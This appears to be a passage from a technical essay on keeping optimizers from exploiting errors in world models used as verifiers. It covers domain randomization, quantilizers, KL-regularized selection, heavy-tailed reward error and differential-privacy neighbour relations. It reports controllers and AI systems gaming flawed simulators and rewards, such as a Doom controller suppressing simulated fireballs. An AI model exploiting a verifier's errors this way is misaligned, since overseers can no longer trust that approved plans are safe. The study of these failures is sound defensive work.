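
Averaged over both tasks, the match with reality scored 7.9 with measured noise, 5.9 with no noise and 6.1 with double the measured noise. The gap between 7.9 and 5.9 is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the researchers assigned these scores subjectively, and they acknowledge that they had no objective measure.

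One controller from the noiseless simulation earned a high score there by turning exactly 90 degrees each time and circling the room indefinitely. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, and because the network did not use the sensors on one side, the robot drifted into objects. Averaging over noise removes narrow errors of this kind.

A controller from the double-noise runs failed in the opposite way. It used a light sensor on each side of the robot to drive the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received slightly too little light to trigger forward motion. In simulation, the extra noise regularly pushed both readings over the threshold, so the robot advanced. The controller was one of the better lamp-seekers in simulation, scoring 7, but it scored only 2 for its match with reality. The real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.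 Too much noise is itself a false assumption about the world, and because it was present throughout the simulation, it acted like a systematic error, and the search could find controllers that relied on it.

### Varying the simulation between trials

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that the extra noise had failed because it was present in every trial, so a controller could rely on it. He proposed varying the simulation between trials, including the amount of noise. He divided a simulation's features into those that the behaviour needs and that have a basis in reality, and arbitrary ones that fill the gaps. The designer varies the first group slightly, so that controllers tolerate inaccuracy, and the second group so much that controllers that depend on it score unreliably.

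To test the method, Jakobi evolved a controller for a task that required memory. A Khepera robot drove down a corridor past a light on one side, and at a T-junction it had to turn towards the side where the light had been. The simulation had about 300 lines of code and two small look-up tables. It accurately modelled only an endless corridor and treated the sensor readings at the junction as arbitrary. Controllers that scored reliably in this simulation also performed the task robustly on the real robot. The method also produced controllers that robustly steered a different real robot towards a triangle and not a square.

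Roboticists now call this approach domain randomization. They have used it to train robots to grasp objects and drones to avoid collisions, varying the lighting, textures and friction. The braking example shows why it matters when the variation takes place. Suppose a car brakes from 32 metres per second with 100 metres of road. M calculates the stopping distance as v²/c with c = 16, the value for dry asphalt, and predicts that the car will stop within 64 metres. On the wet road, where c is 10, the car needs 102.4 metres and runs out of road.

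The engineers now draw c at random between 8 and 16. If they draw it once per trial, the car fails whenever c is below 10.24, which is 28 percent of trials, so the flaw in the plan is obvious. If they draw a new value every tenth of a second, the high and low values average out. The car stops in about 85 metres, give or take 3, and passes almost every trial, because no simulated road is wet all the way.

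The range of the variation matters just as much. If the engineers draw c once per trial but only between 12 and 16, because they did not consider rain, the car always stops within 86 metres in the trials and the unsafe plan passes. The wider range, from 8 to 16, catches the unsafe plan but also rejects some safe ones. To pass every trial, a plan can start from at most 28.3 metres per second, although 31.6 would be safe on the real wet road.

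Domain randomization can therefore protect against a systematic error, including a broad one, if the designers know which assumption might be wrong and choose a range that contains the true value. Jakobi claims more strongly that the simulation can be as inaccurate as you like so long as the designer follows the method. But the method requires the designer to find every arbitrary feature, which he calls the most difficult part. He also warns that with too much variation, reliable controllers may not evolve.

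### A learned game at five temperatures

Khepera's simulation consisted of equations that people had written. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) tested noise in a simulation that a neural network had learned. The network simulated a video game based on Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs from monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. The network learned from recordings of random play to predict the next frame in compressed form and whether the player dies. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside the learned simulation.

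The network outputs a probability distribution over next frames, and the simulation samples from it. The temperature, τ, sets how random the sampling is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then had it play the real game. The last column is the virtual score minus the real one, which is the analogue of e(q).

| Temperature τ | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game | Overrated by |
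|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

Controllers trained at low temperatures got near-perfect scores in the simulation, but in the real game they scored slightly below the 210 that a player moving at random gets. In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber saw a controller move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, and even made fireballs disappear as they formed. The controller could read all of the network's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find. More randomness made them harder to find, even though the controller could still read the full state.

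Blurring exploits explains only part of the improvement in the table. At τ = 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Every controller got a nearly perfect score, so no search was needed to find that error. Raising τ to 1 restored the randomness that the network had learned from the real game, which made the simulation more accurate. The comparison between τ = 1.00 and τ = 1.15 isolates the effect of added noise, and there the real score rose from 868 to 1,092. With 100 games per controller, the difference is about three standard errors, but it comes from one pair of controllers, and another run of evolution might produce a different pair.

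The best temperature could also be identified only from the real scores. The learned game gave its highest score to the setting that did worst in the real game. At τ = 1.30 its score was close to the real one, but the controller did worse than at 1.15. Ha and Schmidhuber treat τ as a setting to tune, but somebody who wants to verify a dangerous plan without trying it has no real scores to tune it with.

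### Many versions of a learned model

Wellmer and Kwok (2021) report in *Dropout's Dream Land* that they could not reproduce these temperature results. They instead varied the simulation with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network. Dropout is normally a training technique, but they also left it on while the controller practised inside the learned simulation, with a new random selection of units at every step. Each selection gives a slightly different model, so the controller has to succeed in a very large number of them.

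The controllers for Doom and a car-racing game were trained only in learned versions of those games. The table shows their average scores in the real games.

| Training environment | Doom | Car racing |
|---|---|---|
| Random play, no training | 210 | −53 |
| One learned model | 849 | 388 |
| One model that averages its predictions over dropout selections | 798 | −53 |
| A different dropout selection at each step | 933 | 610 |

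The third row is a useful control. Averaging the predictions of many models produces another single model with fixed errors. A controller trained in that model did no better than random play at racing. Averaging a plan's score over many models is different because a plan then has to work in most of them to score well.

Wellmer and Kwok also added plain Gaussian noise to the simulated frames of the racing game. Noise with a variance of 0.01 raised the score from 388 to 442, while noise with a variance of 1 lowered it to 180. With dropout, the controllers did best when the simulation was noticeably less accurate. On a slightly modified version of the game, switching off more units kept reducing the simulation's accuracy, but scores in the real game rose until somewhere between 10 and 20 percent of units were off. Beyond that, the simulation probably no longer resembled the task.

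Two of their results do not fit a simple rule that more variety helps. Drawing a new dropout selection at each step worked better on Doom than keeping one for a whole game (933 against 786), although Jakobi advised varying the simulation between trials. This is possibly because dropout here disturbs a network already trained to tolerate it, whereas Jakobi was worried about controllers that depend on unrealistic noise. Switching between two models trained separately on the same recordings brought no gain in racing at best and ruined the controller at worst. The researchers attribute this to the controller's difficulty in reading two different internal states. Any two models trained on the same data would also both lack whatever those data left out.

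Even the best racing controller, at 610, remained far below the 885 that Wellmer and Kwok got by training directly in the real game.

These experiments are old by machine learning standards, and their controllers were tiny. There appears to be no published test of simulation noise against a strong planner on the learned world models of 2025 and 2026. The behaviour the noise was meant to prevent still occurs. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 anecdotes of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, many of them loopholes in rewards or constraints. They argue that large models trained on internet-scale data have not solved the problem and can make it worse.

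### Random choice weighted by score

Noise in the simulation changes which plans score well. Engineers can instead leave the scores unchanged and make the choice among plans random. This requires a reference distribution r, where r(q) is the probability that somebody with no access to M would choose plan q. For example, r could describe the plans human operators have drawn up in the past.

Differential privacy has a standard tool for random choices, the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007. It chooses plan q with probability

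p(q) = r(q) · e^(η·f_M(q)) / Z,

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With η = 0, the choice follows r, and as η grows it concentrates on the plans with the highest scores. If replacing the secret by a neighbour changes every score by at most Δ, then the weight e^(η·f_M(q)) and the sum Z each change by a factor of at most e^(ηΔ). The probability of any plan therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2ηΔ), and setting η = ε/(2Δ) gives differential privacy with δ = 0.

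Machine learning arrived at the same formula from another direction. Developers often train a language model to maximize a learned reward while penalizing it for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖r) = Σ p(q) · ln(p(q)/r(q)),

which is zero if p equals r and positive otherwise. Suppose the penalty has weight 1/η, so that the aim is to choose p to maximize

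Σ p(q)·f_M(q) − (1/η)·KL(p‖r).

To find the best p, write p* for the exponential mechanism's distribution. Taking logarithms of its formula gives f_M(q) = (1/η)·[ln(p*(q)/r(q)) + ln Z]. Substituting this for f_M(q) turns the whole objective into

(1/η)·[ln Z − KL(p‖p*)].

Only the last term depends on p, and its minimum, zero, is at p = p*. The best KL-penalized choice is therefore the exponential mechanism.

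Suppose r is uniform in the example of 1,000 plans, where M scores 990 correctly at 0.5 and overrates ten at 0.8. Each overrated plan is then e^(0.3η) times as likely to be chosen as an ordinary one. The chance of choosing an overrated plan is 4 percent for η = 5, 17 percent for η = 10 and 80 percent for η = 20. The protection depends heavily on the size of the errors. If M had scored the ten plans at 1.0, the chance at η = 10 would be 60 percent instead of 17.

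### The quantilizer and its bound

A different rule, called a quantilizer, limits the damage no matter how large the errors are. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. She meant it as an alternative to agents that maximize a goal that omits something people care about, such as a trading system that makes money regardless of whether it crashes the market.

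A quantilizer ranks the plans by score and keeps the best ones until their combined probability under r reaches a fraction t. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to r. Every plan it keeps has probability r(q)/t, and every other plan has probability zero. (If the last plan only partly fits into the fraction, it gets a correspondingly smaller share.)

Let B be any set of plans, such as those M overrates. The proof of the bound takes one line:

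Pr[choice in B] = Σ p(q) ≤ Σ r(q)/t = (base rate of B)/t,

with both sums running over the plans in B. A quantilizer can thus multiply the base rate by at most 1/t. The proof uses nothing about M's errors, the number of queries or the optimizer's knowledge. Even somebody who knew every flaw in M and chose the scores to cause as much trouble as possible could not exceed the bound, provided they could not change r or influence the draw.

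Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans and ten are overrated, a base rate of 1 percent. At t = 10 percent, the quantilizer keeps 100 plans, including all ten overrated ones, and chooses an overrated plan 10 percent of the time. At t = 1 percent, it keeps only the ten overrated plans and always chooses one of them. The bound gives the same values, 10 and 100 percent, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions.

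All the plans in that example are really worth 0.5, so no choice is better than another. Suppose instead that 50 of the ordinary plans are really worth 0.8, and that M scores them correctly but gives the ten overrated plans 0.9.

| Fraction t | Plans kept | Chance of an overrated plan | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1% | 0.515 |
| 10% | 100 | 10% | 0.65 |
| 5% | 50 | 20% | 0.74 |
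| 1% | 10 | 100% | 0.50 |

Choosing the highest-scoring plan would always give an overrated plan worth 0.5, but a quantilizer with t = 5 percent does much better.

A plain verifier works the same way if somebody submits random plans from r until one passes. With a threshold of 0.7, 60 of the 1,000 plans pass, so this procedure is a quantilizer with t = 6 percent. One in six of the approved plans is overrated. The verifier loses this protection when an optimizer picks the submissions.

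### Where the bound gives no protection

The bound also applies to good plans. If a fraction g of the reference plans is actually good, a quantilizer picks one of them with probability at most g/t, so t can't be much larger than g if the quantilizer is to be useful. If one plan in 10,000 is good and one in 1,000 is overrated, a t small enough to find good plans reliably puts no limit on the chance of picking an overrated one. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that ordinary plans already do fairly well, and are of little use for finding rare plans that no person would have thought of.

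The bound gives no useful guarantee when the base rate is high. In the braking example, where the base rate is 100 percent, a quantilizer chooses an overrated plan whatever t is. The bound is also no use if the base rate is unknown, and measuring it takes many trials in W. Suppose the engineers want the chance of an overrated plan to be at most 1 percent. With t = 10 percent, they need a base rate of at most 0.1 percent. To show this with 95 percent confidence, they need about 3,000 plans from r that all turn out as M predicted. With t = 1 percent, they need about 30,000.

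The bound applies to one draw of a whole plan. If a system quantilizes each of ten successive steps with t = 10 percent, a particular sequence of steps can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under r. The bound also fails if an optimizer can request new draws until a particular plan comes up, so a trusted component has to make the draw once and keep the result.

In practice, a quantilizer could have an AI system generate 1,000 plans and then choose at random among the best 100. Sampling takes more computation as t shrinks. A system trained to behave like a quantilizer would avoid that computation, but one participant in a reader discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought calls how to train such a system an open problem.

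### Heavy-tailed errors and KL limits

A quantilizer caps the ratio of any plan's new probability to its original probability. KL divergence measures only the average logarithm of that ratio, so a small KL divergence still allows a huge increase for a very rare outcome. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how much an optimizer can gain from such increases. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, which corresponds to e(q).

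The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose that under the original behaviour, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Change the behaviour so that one time in 1,000 it produces an output with an error above 1,000. Such outputs previously had a probability of one in a billion, and they are now a million times as likely. The average reward rises by about 1.5, yet the KL divergence is only

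0.001 · ln(0.001/10⁻⁹) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.013.

With more extreme outputs, an even smaller KL divergence is enough. If the new behaviour produces errors above a million once in 100,000 times, the average reward rises by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.0003. But if the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, an average error of 15 would need a KL divergence of at least 112.5.

Kwa and colleagues prove this for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target reward and any positive limit on the KL divergence, some behaviour reaches the target and stays within the limit. If the true value is light-tailed, its average under these behaviours tends to no more than the original average as the divergence goes to zero. By "catastrophic" they mean that the optimization achieves nothing, not that it does harm. The proof shows only that such behaviour exists. They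 say that the outcome of real training depends on its dynamics, and that with a fixed penalty weight the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together.

They also prove a version for selection above a threshold, which applies directly to quantilizers. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected plans returns to the reference average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small t would then gain nothing over r, though its guarantee, the cap on the base rate, would still hold. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without bound.

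To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did most of the rewards for random strings. A search for high-reward strings found none that made rare, extreme outputs worthwhile. Using the best one 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35. They take these results as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, though they cannot rule out that a stronger search would find worse cases.

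A verifier's score is usually a probability between 0 and 1, so it has no heavy tail, and a KL limit still gives some protection. With a KL divergence of at most 0.1, an event with a base rate of 1 percent can reach a probability of about 8 percent, and an event with a base rate of one in a billion can reach about 0.7 percent. The second event can add at most 0.007 to the average score, so an optimizer gains little from it. But limiting the score does not limit the real damage. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that has no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses because its developer has clipped its rewards to a fixed range.

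### Errors that depend on the plan

The favourable results for light tails assume that a plan's error is independent of its true value. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this seems false in practice. Earlier work they cite found that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers the true value, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. They suggest that dependence between error and true value explains the discrepancy.

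Even mild dependence can be enough. In their counterexample, true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Plans with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, while all other plans have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value, and M scores the best plans perfectly. But a plan that scores 10 is almost certainly a mediocre one with a large error, because a true value of 10 is more than 10¹⁶ times rarer. Its true value is about 0.6 on average, and stricter selection never raises the average above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because selection favours the top of the range from −1 to 1. The conclusion is the same either way.)

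A world model's systematic errors are likely to be much less independent than this, since they follow features of the plan such as whether the route is wet. The quantilizer's bound doesn't need independence, but shared causes can raise the base rate used in the bound. If 100 of the 1,000 plans use wet roads and M overrates them all, scoring each 0.8, the base rate is 10 percent. A quantilizer with t = 10 percent then keeps exactly those 100 plans, so it always chooses an overrated one. Noise in the simulated arrival times would not help either, because arriving a second later doesn't change whether the road is wet.

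## Which models would have to count as neighbours

Whoever applies differential privacy has to choose which pairs of secrets the answers must not let anyone tell apart. That choice determines what the noise can protect. Statisticians settled it long ago for databases of people, but nobody has settled it for a world model.

A useful neighbour relation has to meet three requirements. The noise must make M's errors hard to learn. The answers must stay accurate enough for a verifier to distinguish a plan with value 0.99 from one with value 0.9. The designer must also be able to state what the guarantee is relative to, because differential privacy limits the chance of a bad event only to a multiple of its chance under a neighbouring secret, plus δ. If an optimizer would pick the same bad plan just as often under the neighbour, the guarantee holds but gives no protection against that plan.

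### Training datasets that differ in one record

The standard relation applies unchanged if the secret is the dataset S behind M, and engineers can add the noise while training M instead of adding it to the answers. *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this for models that predict how an environment responds to actions. Each record is a whole trajectory, a recorded sequence of states and actions. At each training step, the algorithm draws a random batch from the K trajectories, including each with probability q. It computes how each trajectory in the batch would change the model, shrinks any change larger than a limit C, averages the changes and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC/(qK). With 10,000 trajectories and q = 0.01, a batch has about 100 trajectories, so one trajectory can move the average by at most about C/100, and the noise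 has a standard deviation of z times that amount.

The engineers have to secure this privacy only once. By the post-processing property, they can then answer any number of queries exactly, or even publish M, without weakening the guarantee. If they added noise to the answers instead, the noise would have to grow with the number of queries to give the same guarantee.

The transfer theorem then applies to every later plan, even one that an optimizer chose with full knowledge of M. For a given plan, let φ be 1 for each trajectory in which M mispredicts a kind of situation that the plan relies on, and 0 for all others. The average of φ over the training data differs from its average over fresh data from the same source by at most e^ε − 1 + δ in expectation. An optimizer therefore cannot steer towards situations in which M looks accurate only because it memorized the training data. The bound is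 useful only when ε is small, because at ε = 1 it is already about 1.7, and the two averages can never differ by more than 1.

A neighbour of M is a model that the same procedure would have produced if one record in the data had been changed. It shares every false assumption in M, such as the assumption in the braking example that the road is dry, so adding noise does not protect against bias.

Some experimental evidence suggests that noise of this kind hides little about the model itself. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023) studies attacks that copy a model by querying it. Adding Laplace noise to the training data, with ε around 1, did not stop the copying and had no significant effect on the model's decision boundaries, where a classifier's output switches. An optimizer with a good copy of M can search the copy for overrated plans without querying M again.

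### Models that differ in one transition

The secret can also be M itself. Many world models are Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each possible next state after an action. Two such models could count as neighbours if they differ only in the next-state probabilities for one action in one state.

Suppose a warehouse robot's plan takes it down a ramp once. M puts the chance of a fall at 0.001, the real chance is 0.2, and nothing else can go wrong. M scores the plan at 0.999, and a model with the correct chance would score it at 0.8. To hide which model is answering, the Laplace noise has to be scaled to the difference of 0.199 between the scores, so at ε = 1 its scale is about 0.2.

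This much noise makes a verifier with a cut-off of 0.99 unusable, because it would reject 48 percent of plans that M scores at 0.999 and approve 19 percent of plans that M scores at 0.8. A stricter cut-off does not help, because the ratio between the two approval rates can never exceed e. To approve at most 1 percent of the plans scored at 0.8, the verifier could approve at most 2.7 percent of those scored at 0.999. These figures are for one query per plan, and a second would double the total ε unless the noise doubled too.

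The sensitivity grows if a plan uses the ramp more than once. With ten descents, M's score is 0.999¹⁰ = 0.990 and the corrected score is 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, a difference of 0.88 out of a possible 1.

A result called the simulation lemma gives the general formula. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 to study how a learning system should explore, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replaced it with the tightest possible version. Let p be the largest share of probability that two models place differently at any one step. (It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities.) The proof tracks how much the two models' predictions overlap:

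1. At the start, both models are in the same state, so the overlap is 1.
2. At each step, the models agree on at least a share 1 − p of where each state leads. At least that share of the existing overlap therefore survives.
3. After n steps, the overlap is at least (1 − p)^n.
4. A plan's score is the probability of a safe outcome. The two models can disagree about it only on the part that does not overlap, so their scores differ by at most 1 − (1 − p)^n.

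This is the formula behind Dalrymple and colleagues' guarantee, applied to two models instead of a model and the world. For ten descents with p = 0.199, it gives 0.891, and the actual difference is 0.883.

The older lemma added up the errors as if the models could keep misplacing new probability at every step, even after they had nothing left to disagree about. Lobel and Parr show what this costs in the usual setting of reinforcement learning, where the system earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and a discount factor γ shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, no plan can be worth more than 100. For p = 0.05, the old bound on the difference in value is γp/(1 − γ)² = 495, which is useless. The new one is

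1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) = 83.

Lobel and Parr also construct two models that differ by exactly this amount, so a better proof could not lower it. In one model, the system stays in a rewarding state forever, while in the other it leaves that state with probability p at each step and never returns.

If the neighbouring relation lets one transition change by any amount, the sensitivity is 1, since a certain success can become a certain failure. A designer therefore has to cap the change in a transition's probability at some p, which determines the errors the noise can hide. A verifier with a threshold of 0.99 might tolerate noise of scale 0.003, which raises an answer by 0.01 or more about 2 percent of the time. For 100-step plans in which every step may be off by up to p, that noise allows a p of about 0.00003 at ε = 1. The noise would then hide only errors that lower a plan's true score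 by at most 0.003, which hardly matter.

*Privacy-Preserving Policy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) makes transition probabilities private for a different purpose, to protect sensitive information. It replaces each set of probabilities once with a random set centred near the original, then computes a policy from the altered model. The policy is then private too, by post-processing. If a verifier used the altered model, the random changes would become fixed errors in its results, which is the weakness of frozen noise.

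### Protection that fades with distance

A relation need not divide pairs of models into neighbours and others. In metric privacy, the designer chooses a distance D between secrets, and the protection weakens as the distance grows:

Pr[A(M) ∈ E] ≤ e^(ε·D(M, M′)) · Pr[A(M′) ∈ E].

*Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) applies this to people's locations. A phone could let a weather service learn its owner's city but not the street. Standard differential privacy is the special case where D is the number of records that differ between two datasets.

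An obvious distance between two world models is the largest difference between their scores for the same plan. Adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to one answer then meets the definition. Because ε is now a rate per unit of distance, it can be large. For example, a strict verifier might tolerate noise of scale 0.003, which corresponds to an ε of about 333.

| Largest difference between M and the corrected model | Exponent ε·D | Allowed ratio between probabilities |
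|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 28 |
| 0.199 (the ramp) | 66 | about 10²⁹ |

With metric privacy, the designer doesn't have to name a corrected model, because one level of noise covers every pair of models at once. But it gives the least protection against the largest errors, which do the most harm. Small errors don't stay hidden for long either, because the values of ε add up over successive answers, as *Directional Privacy for Deep Learning* (2022) notes. If 100 answers each contain an error of 0.001, the exponent reaches 33.

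The designer could measure distance differently, for instance by counting the assumptions on which two models differ. A model that leaves out rain would then be one step away from a model that includes it, however much rain matters. The difficulty would remain, because the noise would have to be large enough to cover the full effect of rain on any plan.

The boundary differentially private layer, a defence against copying classifiers, hides only small differences. It perturbs a classifier's outputs for all inputs close to the decision boundary, so that a user cannot tell those inputs apart. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) calls the layer's effect very significant, but adds that in the defence's own experiments attackers could still copy close to 90 percent of the model with a large number of queries. According to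 the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), the researchers who broke the defence flooded the classifier with queries, and then proposed combining the noise with monitoring of what users ask. A verifier's decision boundary is the safety threshold, so such a layer would also hide differences between the plans the verifier most needs to tell apart.

### A model and its corrected version

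The most direct relation makes M a neighbour of M′, the same model with its error corrected. Let B be the set of plans that M overrates. If the answers as a whole satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality for this pair, then by post-processing

Pr[exploit | M] ≤ e^ε · Pr[exploit | M′] + δ,

where "exploit" means that the optimizer ends up with a plan in B. Under M′ nothing in the answers favours these plans, so one might expect the optimizer to choose them at the base rate. With a base rate of 1 percent and δ = 0, the limit is 1.1 percent at ε = 0.1 and 2.7 percent at ε = 1. No other relation yields a statement so close to what a verifier needs.

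Pufferfish privacy, proposed by Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, is an existing framework for pairs like this. The designer specifies a set of possible secrets, a list of pairs of secrets, and a class of probability distributions for the data. According to *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026), listing a pair (s₁, s₂) means that the designer wants to prevent an attacker from working out which of the two is true. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) describes the distributions as what an attacker may already believe. With δ = 0, the answers can change an attacker's odds between s₁ and s₂ by a factor of at most e^ε. An optimizer that starts out 90 percent sure that M ignores rain can therefore be just as sure, or surer, after seeing the answers.

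Later work applied the framework to facts about whole populations, which standard differential privacy leaves visible. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, distinguish two kinds of these facts. The first is a property of the dataset itself, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a disease, which the hospital may want to hide even if the disease's prevalence in general is well known. The second is a property of the source of the data, such as whether a chemical process adds a certain compound with probability 0.2 or 0.8. The second kind resembles a model's bias, since it stays the same however many records the owner collects.

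*Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen and Ohrimenko, 2022) lists pairs of distributions that could have generated the data and requires that the answers not reveal which of the two did. In its census example, a government wants to hide the proportion of people on low incomes to within a chosen margin, so it lists every pair of distributions whose proportions differ by no more than that margin.

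Their noise depends on the longest distance that any bit of probability has to move to turn one distribution of the answer into the other. In their illustration, the first distribution gives the values 1, 2, 3 and 100 the probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Most of the probability stays where it is or moves by 1, but a tenth of it has to move from 100 to 3, so the distance is 97. A designer who accepts δ = 0.1 can ignore that tenth and reduce the noise by a factor of 97. This is a bad choice for a safety guarantee, because δ adds directly to the permitted chance of an exploit and would raise it here by ten percentage points.

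In Chen and Ohrimenko's tests, their mechanisms made an attack that infers such properties less effective, and the answers were much more useful than with noise scaled to large groups of records. This can work for data owners partly because the quantity they publish is different from the one they hide. If the yield of the chemical process differs by only 0.02 between the two recipes, noise of scale 0.02/ε on the published yield is enough to hide the recipe. With a world model, the published answer is a plan's score and the secret is the error in that score. The noise has to be as large as the error, so by the two-model bound the answers from at least one of the two models are often off by half the error or more.

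The designer could use less noise by adding it only to answers about plans on which M and M′ disagree, but the resulting guarantee can hold without providing any protection. For example, M overrates ten of the 1,000 plans at 0.8, when all of them are worth 0.5. If the planner asks about each plan once, the two models' answers differ by 10 × 0.3 = 3 in total, so Laplace noise of scale 3 gives ε = 1.

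| Where the designer adds noise of scale 3 | Planner picks an overrated plan under M′ | Planner picks an overrated plan under M |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 plans | 1% | 1.1% |
| Only the ten plans | 99.90% | 99.96% |

In the second row, 990 plans get an exact answer of 0.5 and the other ten get widely varying answers. One of those ten nearly always gets the highest answer, whichever model is answering. The ratio between the two probabilities is close to 1, as the inequality requires. In the first row the noise does protect, but it is three times as wide as the whole range of scores, so the planner's choice is little better than random.

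All of this assumes that somebody can write down M′. Chen and Ohrimenko assume that a domain expert chooses the distributions and pairs. That is reasonable for a data owner, who knows the secret and wants to keep it from others. But the designers may not know about a false assumption in a world model, while the optimizer might find it. If the designers know that M′ is right, they can use it in place of M.

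If they only suspect an error, they can still use M′ without noise by giving each plan the lower of the two scores. In the ramp example, the verifier would use 0.8 and reject the plan every time. If the suspicion is wrong, the verifier would reject some good plans, but the noisy version rejected 48 percent of good plans and also approved 19 percent of bad ones.

A designer who can't name one correction might list a whole family of them, as in the census example. For the braking car, the family could contain every road on which the car needs v²/c metres to stop, with c between 8 and 16. From 30 metres per second, the stopping distance ranges from 56 to 112.5 metres. Hiding the difference between any two roads in the family at ε = 1 takes noise of scale 56 metres, on a road of 100 metres. If the designer protects only pairs whose values of c differ by at most 1, a scale of 12.5 metres is enough.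 But that noise no longer hides the difference between the dry road (c = 16) and the wet one (c = 10), which is the pair that matters. Their stopping distances are 34 metres apart, so some noisy answers are about 15 times as likely on one road as on the other. A designer who never thought of rain would not have included c = 10 in the family.

### Collections of models that differ in one member

Some research on streaming algorithms already uses differential privacy to hide an algorithm's random choices rather than data. A streaming algorithm processes a long sequence of items with little memory, for example to estimate how many different people have visited a website. It usually relies on random choices, and its accuracy guarantee assumes that the items do not depend on those choices.

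*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) illustrates the danger with a classic method for estimating the sum of the squares of many counts. The algorithm multiplies each count by a random sign, +1 or −1, and stores only the total. The square of that total is correct on average. Suppose there are 1,000 counts, each either 1 or −1, so the true answer is 1,000. If every count matches its random sign, the total is 1,000 and the algorithm returns 1,000,000. An adversary who can learn the signs from earlier answers can make the counts match them.

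Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy*, prevent it as follows:

1. Run k copies of the algorithm on the same stream, each with its own string of random bits.
2. Treat the k strings as a dataset in which each string is one record, and answer with a differentially private median of the copies' estimates. No single string then has much effect on the answers.
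3. On any stream that somebody fixed in advance, each copy is right with probability at least 9/10. The strings are independent draws from a known distribution, so the transfer theorem applies. On a stream that an adversary built from the private answers, the share of copies that are right is still close to nine in ten.
4. The median is accurate as long as clearly more than half of the copies are.

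The alternative, using a fresh copy for each answer, takes as many copies as there are queries. *Adversarially Robust Streaming via Dense–Sparse Trade-offs* (Ben-Eliezer, Eden and Onak, 2021) shows that, for an adversary with a fixed number of queries, the private median needs a number of copies that grows with the square root of the number of queries.

Something like this protection is necessary. In *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs*, Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) attack a widely used algorithm for finding the most frequent items in a stream. The attack needs a number of queries proportional to the number of random functions the algorithm uses. As in the majority vote, only the final query depends on the earlier answers. They also designed a more efficient defence, which hides a smaller unit than a whole copy of the algorithm. All these defences assume that the adversary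 sees only outputs. Woodruff and Zhou report that if the adversary can also observe the algorithm's internal state, no algorithm that uses much less memory than the data takes up can in general estimate such a sum.

In verification, the secret would be a collection of world models, and two collections would be neighbours if they differed in one model. Suppose 100 teams each build a model independently, and the mechanism answers with a noisy average of the 100 scores. One model can move the average by at most 0.01, so at ε = 1 the Laplace noise has a scale of 0.01. The table shows what happens, before the mechanism adds noise, if some of the models overrate a plan by 0.3 and the others score it correctly.

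| Models that share the error | Average too high by | Median too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

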